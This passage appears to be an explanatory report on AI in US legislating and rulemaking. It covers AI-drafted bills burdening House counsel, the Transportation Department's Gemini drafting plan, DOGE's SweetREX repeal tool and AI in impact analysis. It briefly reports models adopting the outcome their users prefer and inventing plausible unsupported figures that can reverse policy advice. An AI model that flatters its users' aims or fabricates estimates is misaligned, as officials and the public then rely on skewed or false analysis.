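Donfried advised members to come to CRS before turning to a chatbot. But if CRS has not yet summarized a bill, an office that wants a summary today has to write one or ask a chatbot. A summary that fails CRS's standards may still be more useful than none. The danger is that the office cannot tell how the summary falls short.

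### What the House's drafters report

The best evidence on AI-written bills comes from people who work with the lawyers who fix them. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) describes a flood of AI-generated proposals, many of them full of errors, reaching the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. Its reporter spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked with the office. One of them, who has advised the office on technology, said its lawyers spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would writing the bill from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

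This is plausible. A lawyer who starts from a sponsor's idea can ask what the sponsor wants and then write it down. If the lawyer instead receives eleven finished pages, they have to work out which provisions the sponsor wanted and which the model added, look up every citation, and then ask the same questions anyway. The answers may also be worse, since Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays a complaint that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the subject as deeply. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March 2026 that text from outside entities, whether human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Lobbyists' drafts cause the same trouble, but a sponsor can get an AI draft without a lobbyist.

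The officials' account has limits, since several of them spoke anonymously and nobody has measured whether fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing one from scratch. The lawyers also notice AI mainly when it has produced a bad draft. If an aide uses a chatbot well and corrects the text before sending it, they may not realise AI was involved. One staff member told Politico that using AI still feels taboo and that people who do it tend not to talk about it.

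Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on. The harm it documents so far is therefore lost time in the drafting office rather than defective law. But this finding does not cover bills that AI wrote in part, such as a bill with three AI-written sections out of twenty or an AI draft that counsel had partly rewritten.

The office was already stretched. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced, as well as 21,484 amendments. To keep up, it grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*. Over the same period, their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. When Burke testified in 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of whom had served for less than a decade. He describes a "training bottleneck", in which the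 experts in a field of law must both draft its bills and train the newcomers. An expert who spends time untangling a chatbot's tax bill has less time for drafting or training.

One of Burke's remedies could let AI drafts through with less scrutiny. In 2025 the office opened its first "formatting only" track, for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. This gives lawyers more time for clients who want that review. But an aide can now take a chatbot's bill to the office and get back a document formatted like any other House bill, although no lawyer has considered what it does. Neither Burke's statement nor the press accounts show how many clients use the track for AI drafts.

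### Has AI caused the extra work?

The 72 per cent rise in requests to the office that Politico cites covers only the first 60 days of each Congress. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* repeats it as a comparison of 2025 with two years earlier, which makes it sound like a full-year figure. Burke's 2026 testimony, as reported by The Next Web, gives totals for the first 13 months, and subtracting the 60-day counts from them gives the number of requests in the months between.

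| Requests to the office | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |

After the first 60 days, the office received fewer requests than in the same part of the previous Congress. Members seem to have sent many of their requests earlier. A new president and one-party control of Congress may have given them reasons to hurry in early 2025, although the figures do not show the reason. If AI drafting were steadily increasing, requests would rise further above the previous Congress's level as more staff took up the tools.

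The longer trend also began too early for AI to be the main cause. Members introduced 6,536 House bills in 2015 and 2016, and 9,709 in 2021 and 2022. Nearly four-fifths of the growth up to 2024 had happened by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the problem within a decades-long decline in Congress's ability to have experts work on policy before it becomes statutory text.

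None of this refutes the officials, who complained mainly about the time each draft takes. A count of requests doesn't measure that time, because a one-page idea and a long, faulty bill each count as one request. Burke also wrote in March 2026 that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload", which treats the increase as still to come. The office could settle the matter by recording which requests arrive with AI-written text and how many hours each one takes.

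### How small errors change a law

In each of the officials' examples, the faulty draft looks finished. One bill defines "State" as the 50 states, which leaves out the District of Columbia and tribal nations. Suppose the bill pays each State to provide hearing aids for children from poor families. The District could not apply, so a child in Washington would get nothing from the programme, while a child a few streets away in Maryland would get a hearing aid. A tribal government that runs its own clinics could not apply either, so the children it treats would depend on the surrounding state's programme to cover them.

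A search for hallucinations would find nothing wrong with this bill, because the definition is valid and no statement is false. Counsel can fix the bill in a minute by adding the District to the definition and naming tribal governments as eligible applicants. But they have to ask the sponsor first, because a sponsor with a tight budget might want to pay only the 50 states.

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to decide whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A deduction lowers a person's taxable income. An exclusion keeps a particular payment, such as an employer's contribution to childcare, out of that income. A credit reduces the tax bill, and if it is refundable, the government pays out whatever is left once the bill reaches zero. A grant is a payment outside the tax system.

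Suppose a sponsor asks a chatbot for a bill that "gives people $2,000 in tax relief for insulating their homes". The table shows what three single people would receive under different versions of the bill, if each spends at least $2,000 and meets the conditions.

| | $2,000 deduction | $2,000 non-refundable credit | $2,000 refundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner who owes no income tax | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
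| Shop worker who owes $1,500, top rate 12% | $240 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Engineer who owes $9,000, top rate 22% | $440 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost to the government | $680 | $3,500 | $6,000 |

The deduction gives the most to the engineer and nothing to the pensioner, who may live in the coldest house. The refundable credit gives all three the same amount and costs almost nine times as much as the deduction. A press release could describe any of the three bills as "$2,000 in tax relief for home insulation."

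A better model will not necessarily avoid this error. Current chatbots can explain the difference between a credit and a deduction, but the sponsor's request did not specify which to use, so the model had to choose. Human counsel would call the sponsor's office to ask. A model could ask too, if the office instructed it to list the open questions before drafting. This would probably prevent more errors of this type than another year of progress in models' legal knowledge.

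Misquoted statutes, by contrast, are plain errors. A bill that changes an existing act usually quotes the words it replaces. If it strikes "thirty days" from a section that Congress has since changed to "forty-five days", the words it is meant to remove are no longer there. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, compared wrong statutory references to software bugs and expects AI to introduce thousands of them. NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*, a summary of Politico's article, adds that misquoted provisions and flawed definitions invite litigation. A judge may then have to decide years later what Congress meant, harming people who relied on the text.

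### Software that can decline to answer

The House already has software that can catch many misquotations. The Comparative Print Suite finds the provision that a bill amends and displays current law with the change marked. It uses natural language processing, an older and broader family of techniques for analysing text by computer, and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Hershowitz told Politico that for this reason it has "no hallucinations".

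A language model may write a fluent amendment to a section that does not exist. The Suite's error message is more useful than such an amendment because it shows the drafter where to look.

The Suite took years to become reliable. It grew out of House rules adopted for the Congress of 2017 and 2018. In 2019 a witness told a House panel that it was "about 90 percent there" and that counsel had to check its results, according to Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019). Even now, it can make mistakes without hallucinating. It checks only where a change goes, so it would put the faulty definition of "State" in the right section and display it without flagging the error.

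Few people who write with chatbots can run this check. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) explains that all House staff have the basic edition, which compares versions of a bill. Only the advanced edition compares a bill with current law. It requires an online course and has just over 400 users among House staff, plus a pilot group in the Senate. Lobby groups are not on the Clerk's list of users. Giving every aide who drafts with AI the advanced edition, and expecting a clean comparison before a bill goes to counsel, would cost little and remove many of the wrong references. Counsel would still have to deal with the definitions and the tax credits.

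Counsel have had less freedom to experiment with AI than their clients. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's lawyers cannot use commercial AI tools, which she called "a complete incongruency". The office had begun to look at such tools by then. Burke testified in March 2026 that a group of its staff was evaluating Copilot to save time on tasks such as legal research.

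### Why there is no automatic test for a good bill

AI has improved quickly at programming and mathematics partly because computers can check the results. Software can test a program or verify a proof, and developers can run such checks millions of times to compare and train models. No equivalent check exists for legislation, and published tests of legal skills mostly measure something other than how well models draft bills.

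*LexGenius* (2025), a set of legal questions for language models, shows why. Nine master's students in law rated the questions, and one criterion was that each must have a unique answer. This makes scoring easy but excludes drafting, because ten good lawyers given the same policy would write ten different bills, and several might be equally good. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes legal tests in which models choose the right holding of a court case, retrieve statutes or judge whether one statement follows from another. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tests whether models can find and reason about existing US state statutes. A model could do well on all of these tests and still write the hearing-aid bill badly.

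*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) had evaluators compare consumer complaints written by several models and by human experts. The evaluators rated the human drafts and those from Claude 3, a model from 2024, above the other models' work, and often praised the humans' "strategic framing". This is only limited evidence about bills, because a statute has to work for people its drafter has never thought of, while a complaint argues one side of a single dispute whose facts the drafter knows.

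There is less research on legislation itself. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a white paper that tested ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's large bill to reform defence procurement. A test on one bill can show what kind of help a chatbot gives, but not how often it fails. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) concludes that models can write impressive private-law documents, such as contracts, but that commercial models are still limited at drafting laws. Much of the research it reviews tested models as old as GPT-4 on exams, so it is weak evidence about what the newest models can do with a bill.

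Software can check some parts of a bill automatically, such as whether a cited section exists, whether quoted words match the current text and whether the bill uses each term it defines. Drafters could also list test cases before anyone writes the bill, as programmers do for code. For the hearing-aid programme, these might include a child in Washington, a child at a tribal clinic and a child who moves between states halfway through the year, each with the result the sponsor wants. A second model could then apply the draft to every case and report the mismatches.

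This would catch the missing District of Columbia only if somebody had put a child living in Washington, D.C., on the list. It would also depend on the second model reading the text as a court would, and courts disagree about how to read statutes. Most importantly, the sponsor has to decide the right result for each case, which is policy work that a two-line request to a chatbot leaves undone.

Until better methods exist, a fair test would need human judges. Experienced counsel could review first drafts of the same bills by current models and by junior lawyers, without knowing which were which. They would record how long each draft took to fix, which errors it contained and how many of its policy choices the sponsor had never considered. CRS could test summaries in a similar way in its planned comparison if its reviewers work blind and it publishes each model's results separately.

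## How do agencies use AI to write and repeal regulations?

Senior officials in US federal agencies have pushed AI drafting and set targets for speed and volume, whereas members of Congress and their aides mostly decide for themselves whether to draft with a chatbot. The Transportation Department planned to use AI to write new rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump launched in January 2025 and Elon Musk first led, built an AI tool for repealing old ones. An agency generally has to write a new regulation to repeal an existing one. The process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*.

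### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers, attended a demonstration of AI drafting. The following month ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use AI to write regulations, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest.

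In a demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into the department's version of Gemini. It produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency uses to open a rule to public comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legally binding text, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force.

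If the department wanted truck owners to inspect their brakes every 18 months instead of every 12, the new regulatory text might be two lines long and the preamble explaining it 40 pages. Gemini could write most of those pages from a few keywords, so the presenter's figure of 80 to 90 per cent may be right as a share of the words. But the department has to explain in the preamble how the longer interval would affect brake failures and crashes, and that requires crash data that the keywords don't contain.

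The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Courts take preambles more seriously because agencies use them to show reasoned decision-making. This legal standard requires an agency to consider the relevant factors and give real reasons for its rule.

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

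Drafting a rule in twenty minutes would leave nearly all of the 30 days for checking it, which might be plenty for a minor rule. But if the department drafted many rules at once, a lawyer with ten drafts would have only three days for each. The department also had fewer people to check them, having lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 attorneys. When lawyers have enough time to rework the AI's first draft, this use is degree 3 on the five-step scale. As each lawyer gets more drafts to check, it moves towards degree 4, where a draft stands unless someone objects.

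Several alarmed employees told ProPublica that rule writers need to know the subject, the existing regulations and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The presenter showed little concern about hallucinations because he expected staff to catch them, which one employee took to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Horton left in August 2025, before the plan existed, and the other critics spoke anonymously. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions, so its side comes mainly from the meeting notes and attendees' memories. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the department's leaders seemed to accept the legal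 and policy risks in exchange for speed.

### What has followed since January 2026

The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule when ProPublica published its report, according to an employee briefed on the matter. The rule was still unpublished at the time, and later press reports on AI in rulemaking do not identify it, so outsiders cannot check how much of Gemini's text remained after review.

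The AI use plans that the department had disclosed by August 2026 list agentic AI for sorting public comments and detecting whether they are favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report. Agentic AI is software that carries out several steps on its own. These uses are more modest than the January plan because they help officials read other people's text rather than write their own.

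The plan may always have been smaller than it sounded. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, but two senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they doubted this, and one thought it was mostly marketing. But a department that drafts with Gemini has little reason to announce it. The public evidence so far is a demonstration, two time targets and one reported draft.

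### SweetREX: how a rule gets onto the delete list

SweetREX, DOGE's AI tool for repealing regulations, is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who had recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Sweet told colleagues that it relied mainly on Gemini models, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, which quotes Wired. In summer 2025, DOGE pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as an "AI solution for regulation extermination".

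Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, later obtained the slides and staff instructions through freedom of information requests. The news site The Lever first reported on them in April 2026, and Jacobin also ran the story as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). The documents are in FedScoop's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*.

Suppose a statute requires subsidised homes to be "safe", and a HUD regulation requires their landlords to have gas boilers inspected every year.

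The software first finds the statutes the regulation cites as its authority and fetches their text from the official US Code website. A language model then checks the regulation against them, following more than 8,000 words of instructions. These include nine criteria for finding rules to cut. Four are legal, such as whether the rule goes beyond the best reading of the statute or settles a major political question without clear authority from Congress. Three concern policy: whether the rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, whether it holds back innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdens businesses. The last two cover rules that merely repeat the statute and rules that treat people differently by race.

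A language model is well suited to finding rules that repeat their statutes, because it has both texts to compare. Determining the "best reading" of a statute is harder, because it often depends on court decisions, and DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material. The policy criteria are harder still to apply, because none of the listed inputs would show what a boiler inspection costs or how many poisonings it prevents. The model would have to guess from the rule's wording and its own general training. DOGE planned to add economic analysis after a rule was already on the delete list, with a basic version when drafting the repeal and a more complex one about a month later.

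The result is a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. One column records, as YES or NO, whether a statute requires the section, and others list clauses to delete from sections that stay. The boiler rule might well get a NO, since the statute never mentions boilers. But Congress often gives an agency power to fill in the details without listing them, so a rule can be lawful and useful even though no statute requires it.

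### Elimination as "the default case"

HUD employees then reviewed the rows. Their instructions were that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case" and that anyone who disagreed should explain why in the spreadsheet.

Employees had to write more to reject a recommendation to delete a rule than to reject a recommendation to keep one. An employee who accepted the deletion of the boiler rule selected AGREE and did not have to give a reason. To keep the rule, they had to select DISAGREE and write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential to the department's core mission, its legal duties or the integrity of the programme. If the software had recommended keeping the rule and the employee wanted to delete it, one sentence was enough. Employees could also select EXCLUDE for rules with special procedural constraints, such as those the agency had negotiated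 with the affected groups.

This is degree 4, although no rule would have been repealed automatically. A policy lead and a lawyer each had to mark their review of a section as complete, and DOGE stressed in its slides that agency teams would make all the decisions. But DOGE's instructions made repeal the default, so an official who wanted to keep a rule had to persuade colleagues, whereas normally the official who wants to repeal it has to do so.

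To defend a rule, an agency also needs someone who remembers why it exists. By June 2025, HUD's legal office had lost 39 per cent of its staff, including many managing attorneys, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). In its instructions, DOGE promised to discuss employees' changes with attorneys "when they are available".

The instructions to the model may have biased the results before any employee saw them. A person familiar with the records said in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* that AI tools tend to adopt the outcome their users prefer, so a model that DOGE prompted to deregulate would recommend more repeals. DOGE could have tested for this by running the same sections again with instructions to look for reasons to keep each rule, then counting how many answers changed. The slides do not mention such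 a test.

### From the spreadsheet to a final rule

Once the spreadsheet was complete, a lawyer would upload it and get back three documents: a copy of the regulation with the deletions marked, a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule. A direct final rule takes effect without the usual comment process unless someone files a significant objection in time. DOGE supplied both the notice and the direct final rule because producing the second took little extra effort. Employees would recommend one of the two, and lawyers would edit the text and send it to the White House for review.

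The instructions reserved direct final rules, as is normal, for routine changes unlikely to draw objections. But a reviewer with hundreds of rows to finish might well classify the boiler rule as routine. The rule would then be deleted unless an employee objected in the spreadsheet or a tenant noticed the announcement in time to object.

If there was a comment period, the software would group similar arguments and the legal team would choose which ones belonged in the final rule. Suppose 4,000 landlords complain about the cost of inspections and one fire chief writes that they uncovered dozens of gas leaks. The agency has to answer the fire chief too, so the team can't choose based only on its own preferences. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears that officials could go further and have AI discard comments that mention race or gender. Government Executive's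 *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that he was thinking of 2025, when DOGE employees had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters each, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. The HUD documents don't show that SweetREX filtered comments this way.

After the team chose its arguments, the software would email a draft of the final rule within minutes, for lawyers to edit and submit.

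DOGE estimated that using AI would cut the work on each section of a rule from 36 hours to 2.4, a saving of 93 per cent. The estimate does not seem to come from real rulemaking. It allows people without AI ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or about a third of a second per comment. Even with ten hours for each section of a 30-section rule, they would have only 11 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The software might therefore save more time than DOGE claimed. But DOGE allowed only 12 minutes for the same work with AI, which gives a lawyer very little time to check whether the software has missed an important comment, such as one from a fire chief.

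### How far the programme got

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that DOGE's tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. The *Post* called it the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". HUD's SweetREX guide uses nearly the same name, so the tool was probably an early version of SweetREX. Skerry writes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that SweetREX was still in development that August.

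Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that one HUD employee said the tool had made several errors. In several places, its output said that the people who wrote a regulation had misunderstood the law, when the tool itself had misread the legal language. This is dangerous in a repeal tool because the error looks like the discovery of an unlawful rule. Nobody has published an error rate, so "several" could mean four mistakes in 1,083 sections, which would be impressive, or four in twenty, if the employee checked only twenty.

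In slides dated 1 July 2025, DOGE proposed going beyond HUD to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate 100,000 of them by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The tool would do most of the work, with some staff feedback, according to the *Post* excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. If even 2 per cent of the deletions were uncaught mistakes, the government would repeal 2,000 rules by accident.

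DOGE expected the cuts to save $1.5 trillion a year, roughly half of the $3.1 trillion it thought all federal rules cost. That estimate is right only if the deleted rules cost about as much on average as the ones that stay, and it leaves out any benefits of the deleted rules. The White House said at the time that no single plan had been approved.

### What has the government repealed?

By the anniversary, nowhere near 100,000 repeals were on the public record. In July 2026 the administration had 702 cuts in the pipeline (Korte, 2026, *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*). The two numbers count different things, since one repeal can remove dozens of sections, but "in the pipeline" also means that many of the 702 cuts had yet to take effect.

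Nobody outside the government can say how many of these cuts began with SweetREX. DOGE stated in its slides that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but did not list them. A person familiar with the records HUD released told FedScoop that neither those records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not include the tool. Wired's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* reports that when Democracy Forward asked for more records, HUD withheld some, partly by citing a legal privilege that does not exist.

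HUD withdrew eight guidance documents on fair housing, effective September 2025, according to Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026). These documents explain how HUD reads the law and are easier to withdraw than regulations. One of HUD's tests was whether a statute prescribed the guidance, which resembles the first column of DOGE's spreadsheet. But both reviews carried out Trump's executive orders on deregulation, so the resemblance is weak evidence that AI was involved.

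DOGE has faded, and the federal personnel office has taken over much of its work, according to Briefly's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on*. SweetREX may have led the government to repeal several hundred regulations or none.

### Virginia and the Treasury

Virginia is openly trying something similar. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut regulation by a third. According to McQue, the platform scans regulations and guidance for text that agencies could streamline, and can draft new wording with citations. Vulcan combines laws and regulations with court decisions, which were not on DOGE's list of inputs.

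The effect of a one-third cut depends on how Virginia counts it. An agency could shorten a 900-word licensing rule to 600 words and keep every requirement, which would help readers but save applicants little. It could also delete a third of the requirements. One of SweetREX's features measured deletions by word count, which created the same ambiguity. McQue gives Virginia's goal but no figure for what the software has cut. She also reports, citing the company, that the federal Education Department uses Vulcan's tools. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied this in a comment below the article.

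The Treasury Department has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents for rescinding them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). The tool does the same two jobs as SweetREX, but the Treasury disclosed it among its AI uses.

Faster drafting may not help the Treasury much. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 231 final tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026, or about 25 a year. It found that the volume of public comments could overwhelm officials, and that some people now write their comments with AI. If the Treasury used a tool to draft more proposals, the same officials would have more comments to read.

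### The case for machine-reading the rulebook

Federal agencies have more rules than their staff can reread. Reviewing 100,000 of them by hand would take 3.6 million hours, according to the Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*. That figure is rough, since it simply multiplies DOGE's estimate of 36 hours per rule, but it comes to about 1,800 people working for a year. No agency will pay for that, so without software most old rules will stay in force because nobody has looked at them. Keeping rules this way is also a default, and under it nobody has to justify even a rule that sends forms to an office that closed in 1996. This counts against the objection from SweetREX's critics that employees had to justify keeping a rule.

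When agencies don't check their rules against each other, people outside government can face conflicting requirements. Suppose one housing rule requires landlords to keep tenants' records for three years and another, written a decade later for a different programme, requires them to destroy the same records after two. A landlord in both programmes cannot obey both rules. The two offices responsible may never have read each other's regulations, but software can take just an afternoon to compare every rule that mentions tenant records. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes this argument for using AI to find duplicated rules and rules that depart from their statutes, so that staff know where to focus. The foundation also warns that a court could reject a final rule full of AI errors.

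Agencies also have a legal reason to review their older rules. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. Agencies wrote many of these rules when courts did defer, so some may now be vulnerable to challenge. An agency is better off finding them itself than waiting for a lawsuit.

Ohio has already used AI to clean up its state code. Jon Husted, who led the project as lieutenant governor and is now a US senator, estimates that it saves $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade. He is judging his own project, but the savings are modest enough to be believable. His Senate bill would have an AI system search federal rules every year for redundant or outdated ones, and would give officials a short deadline to decide on each. Because officials would make the decisions, this is close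 to degree 1, as long as they have time to disagree with the AI's list.

Language models are also well suited to this kind of search. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes that agencies use AI only where checking its output takes clearly less effort than doing the work. Searching for duplicated rules easily meets this standard, because an employee can check a match by comparing the two texts. The same software could also support new regulation by looking for rules that Congress ordered but the agency never wrote.

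### The case against automating repeal

Comparing texts cannot show whether a rule works. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who thinks the government uses AI too little, said at a 2025 event that AI tools are generally poor at judging causes and so cannot answer that question. If yearly inspections prevent most boiler accidents, there will be few accidents on record, and the rule will look like a pointless burden. The evidence for it may be in an old accident report or a retired inspector's memory.

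SweetREX's central question, whether any statute requires a given section, also fails Ascher's test. He points out that a lawyer can readily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits all of them. Confirming that no statute requires a section is hard for the same reason. The software reviewed only the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority, so it could have missed a requirement in a later appropriations act. To be sure that the boiler rule was optional, a lawyer would have to search the rest of the law, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

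Bridget Dooling, a law professor and former official in the White House office that reviews regulations, objects to AI drafting more generally. Ascher quotes her as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who has to write down why inspections should end must find the accident figures and may change their mind on seeing them, while one who edits a finished explanation can polish it without asking whether the conclusion is right. Dooling thinks keeping a "human in the loop" does not solve this, because the law requires agencies to do their own reasoning. Courts have not yet decided how much AI drafting that requirement allows.

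In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) says that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, including to search for rules to revise. Her main reasons are that models invent facts and have a weak grasp of law. Opposing even the simplest searches goes too far, because a wrongly flagged rule wastes only a few minutes of an employee's time. The objection is much stronger against SweetREX, where a wrongly flagged rule was deleted unless someone wrote a defence of it.

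Repealing a safety rule by mistake is also worse than overlooking a redundant one. People may get hurt, and restoring the rule could take another year of rulemaking, whereas an overlooked redundant rule leaves people filling in a pointless form until somebody notices. An agency could get most of the benefit of these tools by using them to flag rules for review and having an official write the reasons for each repeal. That would be far slower than DOGE's 2.4 hours per section, but still much faster than having people read 200,000 rules to find the bad ones.

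## Can AI do the analysis behind a policy?

US agencies use regulatory impact analyses to address questions such as whether boiler inspections save lives, and whether they save enough to justify the cost. Comparing a boiler regulation with its statute cannot answer these questions. Language models can do much of the analysis, since a lot of it is reading, writing and arithmetic. But the conclusion often depends on one or two estimates of cause and effect, and a model can produce such an estimate even when there is no evidence for it.

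### The steps of a regulatory impact analysis

Suppose a housing agency is considering the rule on yearly boiler inspections for the first time. Circular A-4, a White House document, is the federal guide to analyzing such rules. The agency's economists would go through roughly six steps.

1. They set a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. If 40 per cent of landlords already pay for yearly inspections, the rule changes nothing in their buildings, so those inspections count as neither a cost nor a benefit.
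2. They list alternatives, such as inspections every two years or compulsory carbon monoxide alarms.
3. They predict the effects of each option: how many extra inspections take place, how many faults the inspectors find and how many poisonings this prevents.
4. They value the effects in money. For deaths, agencies start from what people accept for small risks. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,300 a year to take on a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $13 million for one expected death.
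5. They discount later effects, because people generally value money now above money later. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of $130 million that arrives in 20 years is worth about $72 million today.
6. They work out the distribution of costs and benefits. Landlords pay the inspector, but if they raise rents to cover the bill, tenants end up paying for their own safety.

A language model can help most with alternatives, valuation and discounting. It can look up what other countries require and the official value of a prevented death, and write the code for the discounting. The baseline, the predicted effects and the distribution depend on facts about boilers, landlords and rents that may not be in any text. To learn how many poisonings the inspections prevent, somebody has to run a trial, or compare places that introduced inspections with similar places that did not.

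A model can find and summarise such a comparison if somebody has published one, but often nobody has. In *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, Shrader and Mechanick (2026) recommend that economists look for research topics in the "to-do lists" of unresolved questions that agencies recently published.

### One number can reverse the advice

The figures in this table are illustrative, based on the assumptions that the boiler rule costs $100 million a year and that each prevented death is worth $13 million.

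| Deaths prevented per year | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $130 million | $100 million | gain of $30 million |
| 8 | $104 million | $100 million | gain of $4 million |
| 7 | $91 million | $100 million | loss of $9 million |

Suppose an AI draft of the analysis puts the number of prevented deaths at 10, and the true number is 7. This error makes a loss look like a gain and reverses the advice to the minister. No study supports the figure of 10, but it sounds reasonable, and an official who checks the draft will find that the multiplication is right, the value assigned to each prevented death is the official one and the inspection prices are real.

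A simple safeguard is to calculate the break-even point. Here the rule's benefits cover its costs if it prevents at least 7.7 deaths a year, so the official can focus on whether there is good evidence that it will.

Agencies often leave an effect out of their benefit-cost calculations because they cannot quantify it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites University of Chicago professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who argue that these gaps may lead to both too much regulation and too little. AI makes it tempting to fill such gaps, but an invented figure would keep readers from seeing that the size of the effect is unknown.

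The number of deaths matters less if the government mainly counts costs. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and ensure that the repeals save more than the new rule costs. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules. Under that order, the agency has to find more than $100 million in savings elsewhere whether boiler inspections prevent 7 deaths or 70.

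### Can AI forecast a policy's effects?

An analyst with no study to rely on has to guess, and a language model may guess better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The results became public after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not trained on them.

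The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations across 862 forecasts, which would be about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. The median error was 0.082 when the forecast was the average effect in the other studies. The models also gave a range for each forecast that was supposed to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

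An agency can therefore learn something about cause and effect from a model that works from text alone. Where no trial exists, a forecast with a range that reflects its uncertainty may well be better than an official's hunch. An agency that uses such a forecast should label it as a forecast and show the whole range. If the range for the boiler rule runs from 4 deaths to 14, the agency doesn't know whether the rule is worth its cost.

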